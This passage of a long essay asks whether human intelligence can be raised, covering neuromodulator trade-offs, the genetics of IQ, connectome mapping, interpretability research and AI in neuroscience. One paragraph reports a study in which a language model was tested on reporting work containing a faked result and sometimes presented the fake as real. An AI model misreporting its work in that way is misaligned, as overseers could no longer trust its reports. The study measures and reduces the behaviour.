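Acetylcholine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, helps people form new memories. Some drugs for Alzheimer's disease work by slowing the breakdown of acetylcholine. Would more of it improve a healthy person's memory?

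Applying the challenge means asking why the brain does not already keep more acetylcholine. Evolution could easily have made this change, since a mutation weakening the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine would have much the same effect as the drug. Scarce food does not convincingly explain it either, because a little more acetylcholine would require very little energy. A good memory would also have been as useful to foragers looking for water as it is to students taking exams. Since none of the usual explanations works, there is reason to suspect that raising acetylcholine has a hidden drawback.

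Raising the brain's level of acetylcholine probably involves a trade-off. The level is high when people are awake but falls sharply in deep sleep, when the brain seems to replay the day's memories and store them for the long term. Gais and Born (2004), in *Low acetylcholine during slow-wave sleep is critical for declarative memory consolidation*, tested whether this fall matters. They had 29 healthy young men learn pairs of words and then raised their acetylcholine during deep sleep with a drug called physostigmine. The drug blocked the usual benefit of deep sleep for remembering the words but did not affect a practical skill the men had learned. The study was small and covered a single night, but it suggests that a constantly higher level would help people learn things and then make them worse at retaining them.

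People could try to avoid the drawback by raising acetylcholine only during the day. Alzforum's *Could Alzheimer's Drugs Mean "Good Night" to Good Memory?* suggests that patients might do better taking their medicine in the morning. Whether this works depends on how quickly the body clears the drug. The body takes about 70 hours to clear half of a dose of donepezil, a common one, so about 85 percent would remain at bedtime 16 hours later. It clears half of a dose of galantamine in about seven hours, which would leave about 20 percent by then.

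But the challenge also applies to the daytime drug, because evolution could have raised the daytime level alone. There may be a trade-off here too. Blocking acetylcholine in awake people made them worse at learning new material but better at retaining what they had already learned. A higher daytime level might therefore help someone who has a lot to learn that morning. It seems unlikely to improve memory in general, although a trial could show otherwise.

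### People who are already far above average

The wide range of human ability is the best evidence against the view that the brain has little room to improve. About one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or more, or about 80,000 people in a country of 60 million. Their heads were small enough for them to be born, they eat ordinary food, and most are healthy. A human brain can therefore work far better than the average one does.

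Defenders of the evolutionary view have to explain why, if such brains are possible and useful, most people don't have them. One explanation is that the right combination of genes is rare. Suppose intelligence depended only on 1,000 genetic variants, each of which came in a better and a worse form, and every person got one or the other by the toss of a coin. The average person would have 500 of the better forms, with a standard deviation of:

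√(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 16

Someone with an IQ of 145 would have about 547 of the 1,000 variants, only 47 more than average. Nobody would have all of them. If the effects of the variants add up, high intelligence requires no special gene and has no hidden drawback. It is rare because few people inherit that many of the variants by chance, and selection is slow to favour any one variant because each has so little effect.

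Improvement is harder if some variants help only in particular combinations, because parents pass on a random half of their genes and break the combinations up. An engineer would have to find and copy the whole combination. However, children of very intelligent parents tend to score well above average, which suggests that the effects of many variants add up, though upbringing also plays a part.

Another explanation is that high intelligence comes with other disadvantages. Short-sightedness is more common among very intelligent people, and some genetic variants linked to higher scores are also linked to autism. But people who score higher as children tend to live longer and are less likely to develop schizophrenia. This is partly because they tend to have better jobs and smoke less, so it does not prove that their brains are healthier. Still, one would not expect these results if high intelligence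 usually harmed health seriously. It might have had other disadvantages in the distant past, such as mothers dying in childbirth, that would not appear in modern health records.

Harmful mutations offer a more hopeful explanation. Natural selection removes them, but new ones keep appearing. If u is the chance that a working copy of a gene becomes damaged in one generation, and c is the share of children that a carrier loses as a result, damaged copies settle at a frequency of about:

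q = u / c

If u is one in 100,000 and c is 1 percent, one copy in 1,000 would be damaged. Everyone has two copies of nearly every gene, and thousands of genes affect the brain. If there were 5,000 such genes, the average person would carry ten damaged copies. These round numbers are illustrative, but every human population must carry some harmful mutations for this reason.

If differences in intelligence are partly due to harmful mutations, repairing them could make people more intelligent without any trade-off. Evolution has not made this improvement because it never removes all of the mutations. Van den Berg and colleagues found that rare damaging variants in 26 genes all lower test scores, which fits this explanation. However, the common variants they studied probably affect intelligence for different reasons, and nobody knows how much of the ordinary range of intelligence comes from harmful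 mutations.

Each explanation allows that an average person's intelligence could be raised, though by different means. None shows that anyone could far surpass the most intelligent people who have ever lived. Most of what makes those people exceptional developed while their brains were growing, so an adult may no longer be able to acquire it.

### What the argument rules out

The evolutionary argument is strongest against simple, general boosts for healthy adults, such as a pill that improves all kinds of thinking by raising the level of one natural chemical. Early humans probably had mutations with similar effects, and any that were clearly useful and had no serious drawback would have had a good chance of spreading. Even against such boosts, the argument gives only a reason for doubt, because a useful mutation can die out by chance or fail to spread in time.

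The view that the evolved brain resists improvement is a much weaker objection to a modest increase in brain growth, the repair of harmful mutations, or new combinations of variants that healthy people already carry. In each case, there is a good reason why evolution might not have made the change. To repair harmful mutations, for example, researchers must first know which ones do harm. For improvements like these, missing knowledge may be a bigger obstacle than the brain's resistance to change.

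Evolution could not have made a silicon brain implant, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that this explains why evolution has not already made the same improvement only if it also could not have achieved the effect in another way. If a chip merely let people remember more, one would still have to ask why the brain has not evolved more tissue for memory. That question would not arise for a chip that did exact arithmetic millions of times a second, because neurons are far too slow to do the same. Such a chip might, however, be more like a built-in calculator than an increase in the brain's own capacity.

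## What happens when all the data are available

Researchers have already tried something close to the library test, in which people of present ability receive the facts they lack. They have wiring diagrams of a worm's nervous system and a fly's brain, and they can inspect computer chips and artificial neural networks in every detail. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected better tools to shift the main difficulty in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it. If limited ability is the obstacle, researchers should still be stuck when they have all the data they want.

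### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. It usually has 302 neurons, which are so similar from one worm to the next that each has a name. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of how these neurons connect, traced from electron microscope images of very thin slices. The map had a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's underside, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) added new images and corrections. The paper describes wiring as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, but perhaps not enough.

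The wiring has helped researchers work out which neurons make a worm back away from a touch. Predicting how every neuron responds when any other becomes active is harder. Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured these responses directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). In 113 worms, they used light to switch on one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head, and compared the results with a simulation based on the wiring.

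They scored the simulation with a standard measure of accuracy:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. When the researchers used a computer to find the best strength for each connection, and whether it should excite or inhibit the next neuron, the predictions improved but were still poor.

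One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without a direct connection. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the neurons' responses matched the wiring better, though still not well. The same pair of neurons could also respond differently from one trial to the next, perhaps because of what the worm had recently done.

Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment. The researchers had to hold the worms still and had altered their genes in a way that made them less active than usual. The simulation also relied on common assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. But the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, so they probably captured something real that the wiring lacks.

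Other simulations have had mixed results. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates the core neurons involved in crawling. With no stimulus, the simulated neurons settled into a state that favoured forward movement, in line with earlier research. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* used the wiring to find groups of neurons that tend to be active together, but these groups didn't match those seen in measured responses.

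Nearly forty years after White's map, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists as an open question how much detail a simulation would need to reproduce everything a worm does. It also describes a 2023 proposal to disturb every neuron in turn and work out how each one converts its inputs into outputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. Even with the wiring, worm researchers still lack a great many facts.

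### A fly's brain and a grain of mouse cortex

In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain. The preprint of *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports about 130,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Software also predicted from images of the brain which chemical each neuron releases, which is a good indication of whether the neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

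Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to simulate the whole brain. They treated all neurons as alike and assumed that neurons joined at more points affect each other more strongly. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to those that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They made similar predictions about how flies clean their antennae, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions tested.

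Another team, led by Janne Lappalainen, had only partial maps of the fly's visual system. They built a network with that wiring and trained it to detect movement, which filled in the unknown connection strengths. Many of the simulated neurons then responded much as real ones do, so the circuit's wiring and purpose were enough to predict a good deal about its neurons.

These results are much more encouraging than the worm's, though the comparison is uneven. Feeding and antenna cleaning are fairly direct reactions to a taste or a touch, whereas Randi's team examined every pair of neurons they could measure. Many worm neurons also send smoothly varying signals instead of the all-or-nothing pulses common in other animals. Nobody has used the fly's wiring to explain everything a fly does, including how it remembers a smell.

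A map of one fly's brain may also be a poor guide to another's. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared the FlyWire brain with a large part of a second fly's brain. The strong connections were mostly the same, but the number of contacts between neurons varied a surprising amount, even within one animal. One type of neuron needed for learning and memory was almost twice as common in the first fly as in the second.

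The most ambitious map of mammalian brain tissue so far covers a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS project recorded neurons while a mouse watched videos, then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. The researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons and traced the structure of about 60,000, along with 500 million connections, according to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*.

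With both kinds of data, researchers could ask which neurons connect to which. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found that neurons are more likely to connect if they respond to similar features of an image. A general rule like this could make a huge wiring diagram easier to understand, though it does not explain how the mouse recognises anything.

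The MICrONS researchers also trained an artificial neural network to predict how the mouse's neurons would respond to new kinds of image. Researchers can test thousands of images on the network and then show a mouse only the most interesting ones. But the network is itself hard to understand, so for now it helps more with prediction than with explanation. It also covers only a tiny part of a brain. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the piece they mapped, and a human brain is more than a million times larger than that piece.

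### A chip that people already understand

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a brain, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used an almost identical one.

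Another team had already dissolved the casing of several copies of the chip in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, are connected. Their simulation was accurate enough to run real games, and it showed the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording could also change any part of it, so they had more complete access to the chip than any neuroscientist has ever had to a brain.

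They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if they were three behaviours of an animal. They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing.

Jonas and Kording's first test copied how neurologists often infer what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after damage to it. They jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. About 1,560 transistors were essential for all three games, and about as many made no difference. Jamming any one of another 200 stopped two of the games, and jamming any one of another 186 stopped only one.

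There are no *Donkey Kong* transistors, though a neuroscientist who found something similar in a brain might announce the discovery of their equivalent. The transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two digits, and each game happens to need a slightly different set of operations as it starts. The games differ mostly in the programs stored in their cartridges. Similarly, someone who broke the Q key on a typewriter could no longer type "queen" but could still type "king", and this wouldn't mean that the key was specifically for writing about queens.

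The second test was meant to find what each transistor responds to. Neuroscientists have described many neurons this way since David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's brain that fire most when the cat sees a line at a particular angle. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a firing, and compared how often a transistor fired with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. Some transistors seemed tuned to a certain brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they presented had no direct role in setting it. The transistors were probably busier at some stages of the game than at others, and the brightness changed with those stages too.

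Their other methods also found patterns without explaining much:

| Method | What it seemed to show | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | There are several types of transistor | They are all of one physical type |
| Averaging the activity of each area | Areas have rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products and reveal little about the computation |
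| Checking whether activity in one area predicts activity in another | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator (which stores results) does not affect the chip's other number stores | It does affect them |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but neither explains how the chip computes |

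Engineers explain that the chip reads an instruction from memory, sends numbers to the circuit that can carry it out, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction. Computer science students learn this in an ordinary course. None of the analyses produced that explanation, partly because they related single transistors directly to whole games and left out the circuits in between.

A small team designed the chip in a few years, so the failure cannot mean that the chip is too complicated for human minds. Jonas and Kording blame the methods. They think researchers would have done better if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or if they had known that processors contain adding circuits and had looked for them.

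The experiment still has some bearing on human ability. The chip's designers understood it because they had built it, which is easier than working out someone else's design. The brain evolved, so there is no record of its design to consult. But Jonas and Kording deliberately used standard methods in a simple way, and did not test what a determined team could discover if it was free to invent new ones.

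### Why a trained network is hard to describe

Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison to the brain, because nobody designs the details of how they work. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each of which has a weight that sets its strength. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The basic rule fits on one line:

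new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here w is a weight, E is the size of the error, and η sets how large each adjustment is. The last term measures how the error changes when the weight changes slightly.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand that code. After training, the network has millions of weights. Researchers can read every one, but they cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

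Lillicrap and Kording suspect that no short explanation of the trained network exists. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have written books about Go for centuries without finding rules that come close to being as effective. When researchers tried to shrink networks that recognise everyday images, they could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even those meant nothing to a human reader.

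They argue that this is because much of what a network learns is facts about a complicated world. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children often carry them, and that a red one features in a famous song. No one could work these facts out from general principles, so a complete account of a brain that knows about balloons has to include them. By contrast, the rules by which a brain grows and learns must come largely from its genes, whose instructions are far shorter than a description of the finished brain.

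Physicists can predict a great deal about a gas from its temperature and pressure, without following each atom. Some scientists hope for a similar summary of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording doubt this will work for complicated tasks, because neurons, unlike the atoms of a gas, are not interchangeable. Each neuron may carry traces of everything that has happened to the animal since birth.

If Lillicrap and Kording are right, understanding how some brains come to learn and reason better than others may be enough to raise intelligence, without a list of everything a person knows. But the rules in the genes are far longer than 100 lines of code, and Lillicrap and Kording only conjecture that people can understand them. Those rules would also leave out any general method of reasoning that a brain learns from experience.

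Not every trained network resists a short description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of a simulated network of 5,000 units whose activity varies in only six independent ways, because its connections follow a simple pattern. And in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to add numbers on a circular scale, like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. The network treated the numbers as angles and combined them with a rule from school trigonometry:

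cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Nanda's network first memorised its examples and only later learned this rule. Such a change often makes a network simpler inside, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). So training can sometimes produce a method that people can recognise, at least when the task has a neat solution, which conversation and cookery probably lack.

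### Interpretability in 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how trained networks compute. Researchers can record everything that happens inside a large language model (a network trained on vast amounts of text), rerun it as often as they like and change any part of it. Even so, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* describes the field as having many intriguing results but little agreement about basic concepts.

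In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported one of the field's more striking results. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment, even if it was writing about something else. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, they calculated how a slight change in its activity affects the activity at the end, on average, over 1,000 pieces of text:

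J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity in this layer)

They used J to translate the model's internal activity into a ranked list of words. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list included "nine" in one set of layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in what the model wrote.

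The researchers also showed that these patterns affect what the model does. They asked it to think of a sport, and it was about to answer "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "rugby".

This is much more than anyone could do with a network of this kind in 2019, but the method has large gaps. The patterns it identifies account for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity, though other methods can find some of what is in the rest. Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of some of the lists of words, especially in roughly the first third of the layers. They also do not know what causes a concept to enter the part of the model's activity that the method identifies. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates the three.

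Nanda, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried the method on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports the results in a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The main findings held up, but the tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks the failures could be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model.

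Nanda also distinguishes between finding the quantities a model uses and finding how it calculates them. The new method does the first. It can show that a model calculated nine as a step toward seven, but not how it squared three to get nine. He thinks hardly any method in the field reliably catches everything important that happens inside a model.

Partial understanding of a model has already helped researchers change it deliberately. Gurnee's team predicted that they could change how a model silently reasons by changing what it would say if someone interrupted it. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to respond to interruptions by reflecting on principles such as honesty, then tested it without interruptions on tasks where it had to report on work that included a faked result. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed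 the internal patterns for words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22, so the training had worked largely for the reason they expected.

### Whether to blame ability or methods

If researchers have all the data about a system and still cannot explain it, they may not be clever enough, or they may have the wrong kind of data or poor methods for using it.

The worm is mainly evidence that wiring is the wrong kind of data, or at least not enough of the right kind. White's map doesn't describe how every type of cell behaves, as the imagined library would. The fly supports the same reading, since a fairly small amount of extra information about which neurons excite and which inhibit made its wiring map much more useful. The mouse data are too recent, and cover too little of the brain, to support either reading.

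The chip example shows that people who have every fact can still fail because their methods are poor. Limited human ability may still be part of the cause, because someone has to invent better methods, and the library would not contain them. But others can usually learn a method once it exists, so a shortage of good methods is more likely to slow researchers down than to stop them permanently.

Large neural networks are the best evidence of limited ability. Researchers can read every weight and run unlimited experiments, yet they still cannot explain most of what such a network does. Whether an explanation is short enough to understand depends on the reader. An account with 100,000 interacting parts far exceeds human working memory, but a mind with a much larger working memory might understand it. Lillicrap and Kording allow that machines more intelligent than people might one day understand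 networks that people never will. They also allow that no mind, human or machine, could understand them, in which case limited ability would not be the obstacle.

It is too early to tell whether poor methods or limited ability is the main obstacle. Researchers have studied large networks closely for only about a decade, and in that time they have learned to read and change some of a model's intermediate steps. If they keep explaining larger and larger networks with better tools, poor methods were probably the main obstacle. If progress stops even as the tools improve and the data and number of researchers grow, limited ability will look more likely, especially if a more intelligent machine then succeeds with the same data.

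## Whether more thinking speeds up research on the brain

Nobody can run the abler-minds test, because no group of researchers is far cleverer than today's best. But some scientists are cleverer than others, the number of scientists has grown greatly, and artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of their thinking. All three offer some evidence of what happens when researchers bring more thought to the same facts.

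If limited ability holds back brain research, extra thinkers should make discoveries from data already in the journals. If missing knowledge holds it back, they should soon run out of things to find and have to wait for new experiments. If the brain itself is hard to improve, they may explain it better without finding any way to raise intelligence.

Waiting for experiments can cancel most of the benefit of faster thinking. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and experiments take up the rest. If thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

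speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If thinking takes up half of a research project's time, instant thinking would only double the project's speed. If a trial takes two years to plan and twenty years to run, instant planning would make the whole trial only 1.1 times as fast. These estimates apply only if researchers still run the same experiments, and better thinkers might skip some by predicting the results.

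### More researchers and abler researchers

Adding researchers has brought smaller and smaller returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) compared the rate of progress in several industries with the number of people doing research. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

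Bloom's figures fit both the ability view and the knowledge view. The remaining ideas may be harder to think of, or researchers may have already made the discoveries that cheap instruments allowed and need expensive instruments for the rest. The figures are also weak evidence about the effect of thinking alone, because the extra researchers ran experiments too, and nobody knows whether they were as able as their predecessors.

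Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, studied American inventors. Their age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years a decade, their teams were growing by about 17 percent a decade, and they were becoming more specialised. Jones attributes these trends to each generation having more to learn before it can add anything new. This looks like a limit of ability, since a mind that learned ten times faster could easily absorb the extra knowledge. But teams would also grow if experiments needed more kinds of equipment. A study that combines gene editing, microscopes and statistics may need a specialist in each, however clever they are.

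Studies of individual scientists separate the effect of ability from the effect of the number of scientists. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 gifted children who had taken a mathematics test by the age of 13. More than 25 years later, among people with the same level of degree, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This may be partly because more able people get jobs in better laboratories, where they have more data.

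Mathematicians don't need laboratories, so their output gives a cleaner comparison. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) traced the careers of teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each extra point on the 42-point exam was associated with 2.6 percent more publications and 4.5 percent more citations in mathematics. Contestants from poorer countries later produced much less than equally high scorers from richer ones, so output also depends on opportunity. Abler people seem to get more out of the same facts, at least in mathematics, but none of these studies measures how much a shortage of abler researchers holds back brain research.

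### Predicting the results of neuroscience

AI might help more directly, because it can read far more than any person. When announcing partnerships with two large research institutes in February, Anthropic (2026) said that turning biological data, including maps of whole brains, into validated insights was a fundamental bottleneck. The company sells AI to scientists, so it has an interest in making this claim, but researchers can test it.

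*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test called BrainBench. The researchers took summaries of papers that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions. Neuroscientists and language models then had to pick the real version.

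The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues measured how surprising each version was to a model, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each word, or part of a word, based on the text before it. If a model assigned every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

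The models averaged 81.4 percent correct, and the 171 human experts averaged 63.4 percent. Even the experts who knew the most about a given topic scored only 66.2 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so if each test-taker knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, the models knew about 63 percent of them and the experts about 27 percent.

The models did much worse when they had only the sentences containing the result, so they were using the background and methods. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. The published literature therefore seems to contain more information about future results than experts manage to extract, which is what the ability view predicts.

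But the task may not have needed much thinking, since fairly small models did about as well as larger ones. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on backwards text also did very well on BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general learners of patterns. The models probably beat the experts because they had been trained on more text than the experts had read. Other people had also already devised and run each experiment and narrowed the possible results down to two.

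Predicting a result without that help is harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some are multiple choice, and others require a number or a written answer. The models were right 14 to 26 percent of the time, and human experts about 20 percent.

The experts' one large advantage was knowing when their predictions were likely to be right. They were right about 5 percent of the time on results they thought nobody could predict without doing the experiment, and about 80 percent of the time on those they thought most predictable. The models were right about 20 percent of the time regardless of their confidence ratings. A laboratory could therefore safely skip some experiments based on the experts' predictions, but not the models'.

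When Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background facts that experts had chosen from earlier papers, accuracy rose by about 3 percent. It often fell when the models supplied their own. A mind that could improve intelligence from published data would have to find the few relevant facts itself, among millions of papers. The study used models from 2025 and earlier, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and later ones may do better.

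### AI that analyses brain data

Newer models can write and run their own programs, so researchers can test them with a data set and a problem instead of a quiz. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on twelve such problems. It compared each model's score with those of a simple program that used no expertise and a method scientists had already published. On six of the seven problems in physics and astronomy, at least one model beat the published method on average. The same was true of only one of the five neuroscience problems.

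| Neuroscience problem | No expertise | Published method | Best model's average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identify which type of model produced some simulated brain activity | 0.00 | 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Recognise autism from scans made at unfamiliar hospitals | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Recover the hidden settings of a simulated brain | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Work out neural activity from the blood-flow signal in a scan | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
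| Predict how a simulated brain responds to an intervention | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

Missing facts cannot explain these shortfalls, because the published methods did better with the same data. The models had less than an hour for each attempt and no internet access, so some might have matched the published methods with more time. On two of the problems where every model did worse than the published method on average, the best single attempt beat it.

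*BrainPilot* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for brain research whose results were similarly uneven. The system got full marks with each of two underlying models for checking whether software had correctly removed the skull from brain scans, though one model needed extra expert knowledge. On a task that involved tracking the worm *C. elegans*, the system never scored above 0.15 out of 1. Each score came from a single attempt.

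Some failures have more to do with tools than with intelligence. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues asked several AI agents to collect genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the strongest agents were too inaccurate to build a reliable data set. Once the agents could use a program written for the job, their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

AI is therefore not yet the more capable mind the imagined test requires, at least in neuroscience. It has read more than any expert and works faster, but it still performs worse than methods people have already invented. If AI has not found a way to raise intelligence, that is weak evidence that the necessary facts are missing, because AI may lack the ability to find one.

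### Why mathematics moved faster

Mathematics shows what AI can do when it needs no new data. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that a year later, AI was solving several of the unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős each month, including some that had been open for decades.

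A mathematician who wants to prove something about prime numbers already has everything the proof depends on. The work is thinking, and anyone who knows the field can check the result at a desk. In the formula above, p is close to 1. A neuroscientist who wants to know whether a protein affects memory usually has to breed mice, wait for them to grow up and test them.

AI has done less for biology than for mathematics, perhaps because biology lacks facts, but perhaps also because AI is better at mathematics. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward it each time it gets one right. They have no comparable supply of checked answers about the brain. Slow experiments therefore hold biology back both by delaying biologists and by limiting what AI can be trained on.

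Protein design lies somewhere between mathematics and brain research. Anthropic had two of its Claude models design small proteins that would stick to 15 targets, which is often an early step in making a drug. The models worked alone for a day or two, using design programs that specialists had already built. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. In the best set-up, 35 percent of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent.

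Better thinking replaced some experiments. A laboratory needs to test about three designs to find one that works if the success rate is 35 percent, compared with about eight if it is 12.5 percent. But the laboratory tests still took weeks, and sticking to a target is only the start of making a drug. The design programs also depended on decades of earlier experiments on the shapes of proteins. Neuroscience has no equally large collection of data linking changes in the brain to changes in intelligence.

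### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced what seemed to be a clear case of AI finding something new in old data. Its scientists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists use some of them as laboratory tools. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how one copy of Claude noticed an odd repeating pattern beside the gene for one such enzyme, in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies had searched for 21 hours. Anthropic estimated that an experienced scientist would have needed weeks or months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

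The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's team then looked at data from a 2022 experiment by other researchers and found that infected bacteria made large amounts of RNA from the repeats.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings, but the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. He said his group had also analysed the 2022 data about a year before the announcement.

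Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre says he cannot show that the company used his work. He told CNN that he now thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

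Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude noticed the pattern itself. Records show that it examined the DNA directly, and the researchers found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it less likely that Claude was merely recalling Mestre's drafts, but something in its training or instructions could still have pointed it to the right place.

If Claude worked entirely independently, its success would show that public databases contain discoveries that most researchers have missed for lack of time to look. Even then, it would not show that the discovery needed more than human ability, because Mestre says a small group of people had already made it. Finkelstein thinks AI is strongest at searches so long and dull that students would give up. If brain research is similar, a shortage of labour is part of the problem, along with missing knowledge and limited ability.

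Claude found a pattern, and the next steps need a laboratory. Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into ordinary gut bacteria and confirmed that the bacteria made RNA from them. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses this RNA. Nobody knows what the system does. The search took less than a day, but finding out will probably take much longer, as the knowledge view would predict.

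### A result that would decide the question

The clearest evidence that limited ability is the obstacle would be an AI that used only published data to design a treatment that raised the intelligence of healthy people. Researchers would still have to run a trial, but only to check whether the treatment worked. If they used the results to adjust the treatment and tried again, its design would also depend on new facts from the experiments.

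The enzyme dispute suggests that the developers should also publish their instructions to the AI and a full list of what it had read, and confirm that no human group was already working on the same idea. They should commit to a few proposals in advance, because an AI that suggested 10,000 treatments would probably be right about one by luck.

A large gain would be easy to confirm because, by the formula for trial sizes given earlier, a trial could detect an increase of thirty IQ points with only a handful of people in each group. But if the treatment worked only before birth, an AI could identify it twenty years before anybody could be sure that it worked. Testing whether a treatment helped healthy mice learn would provide weaker evidence, but researchers could do it within months.

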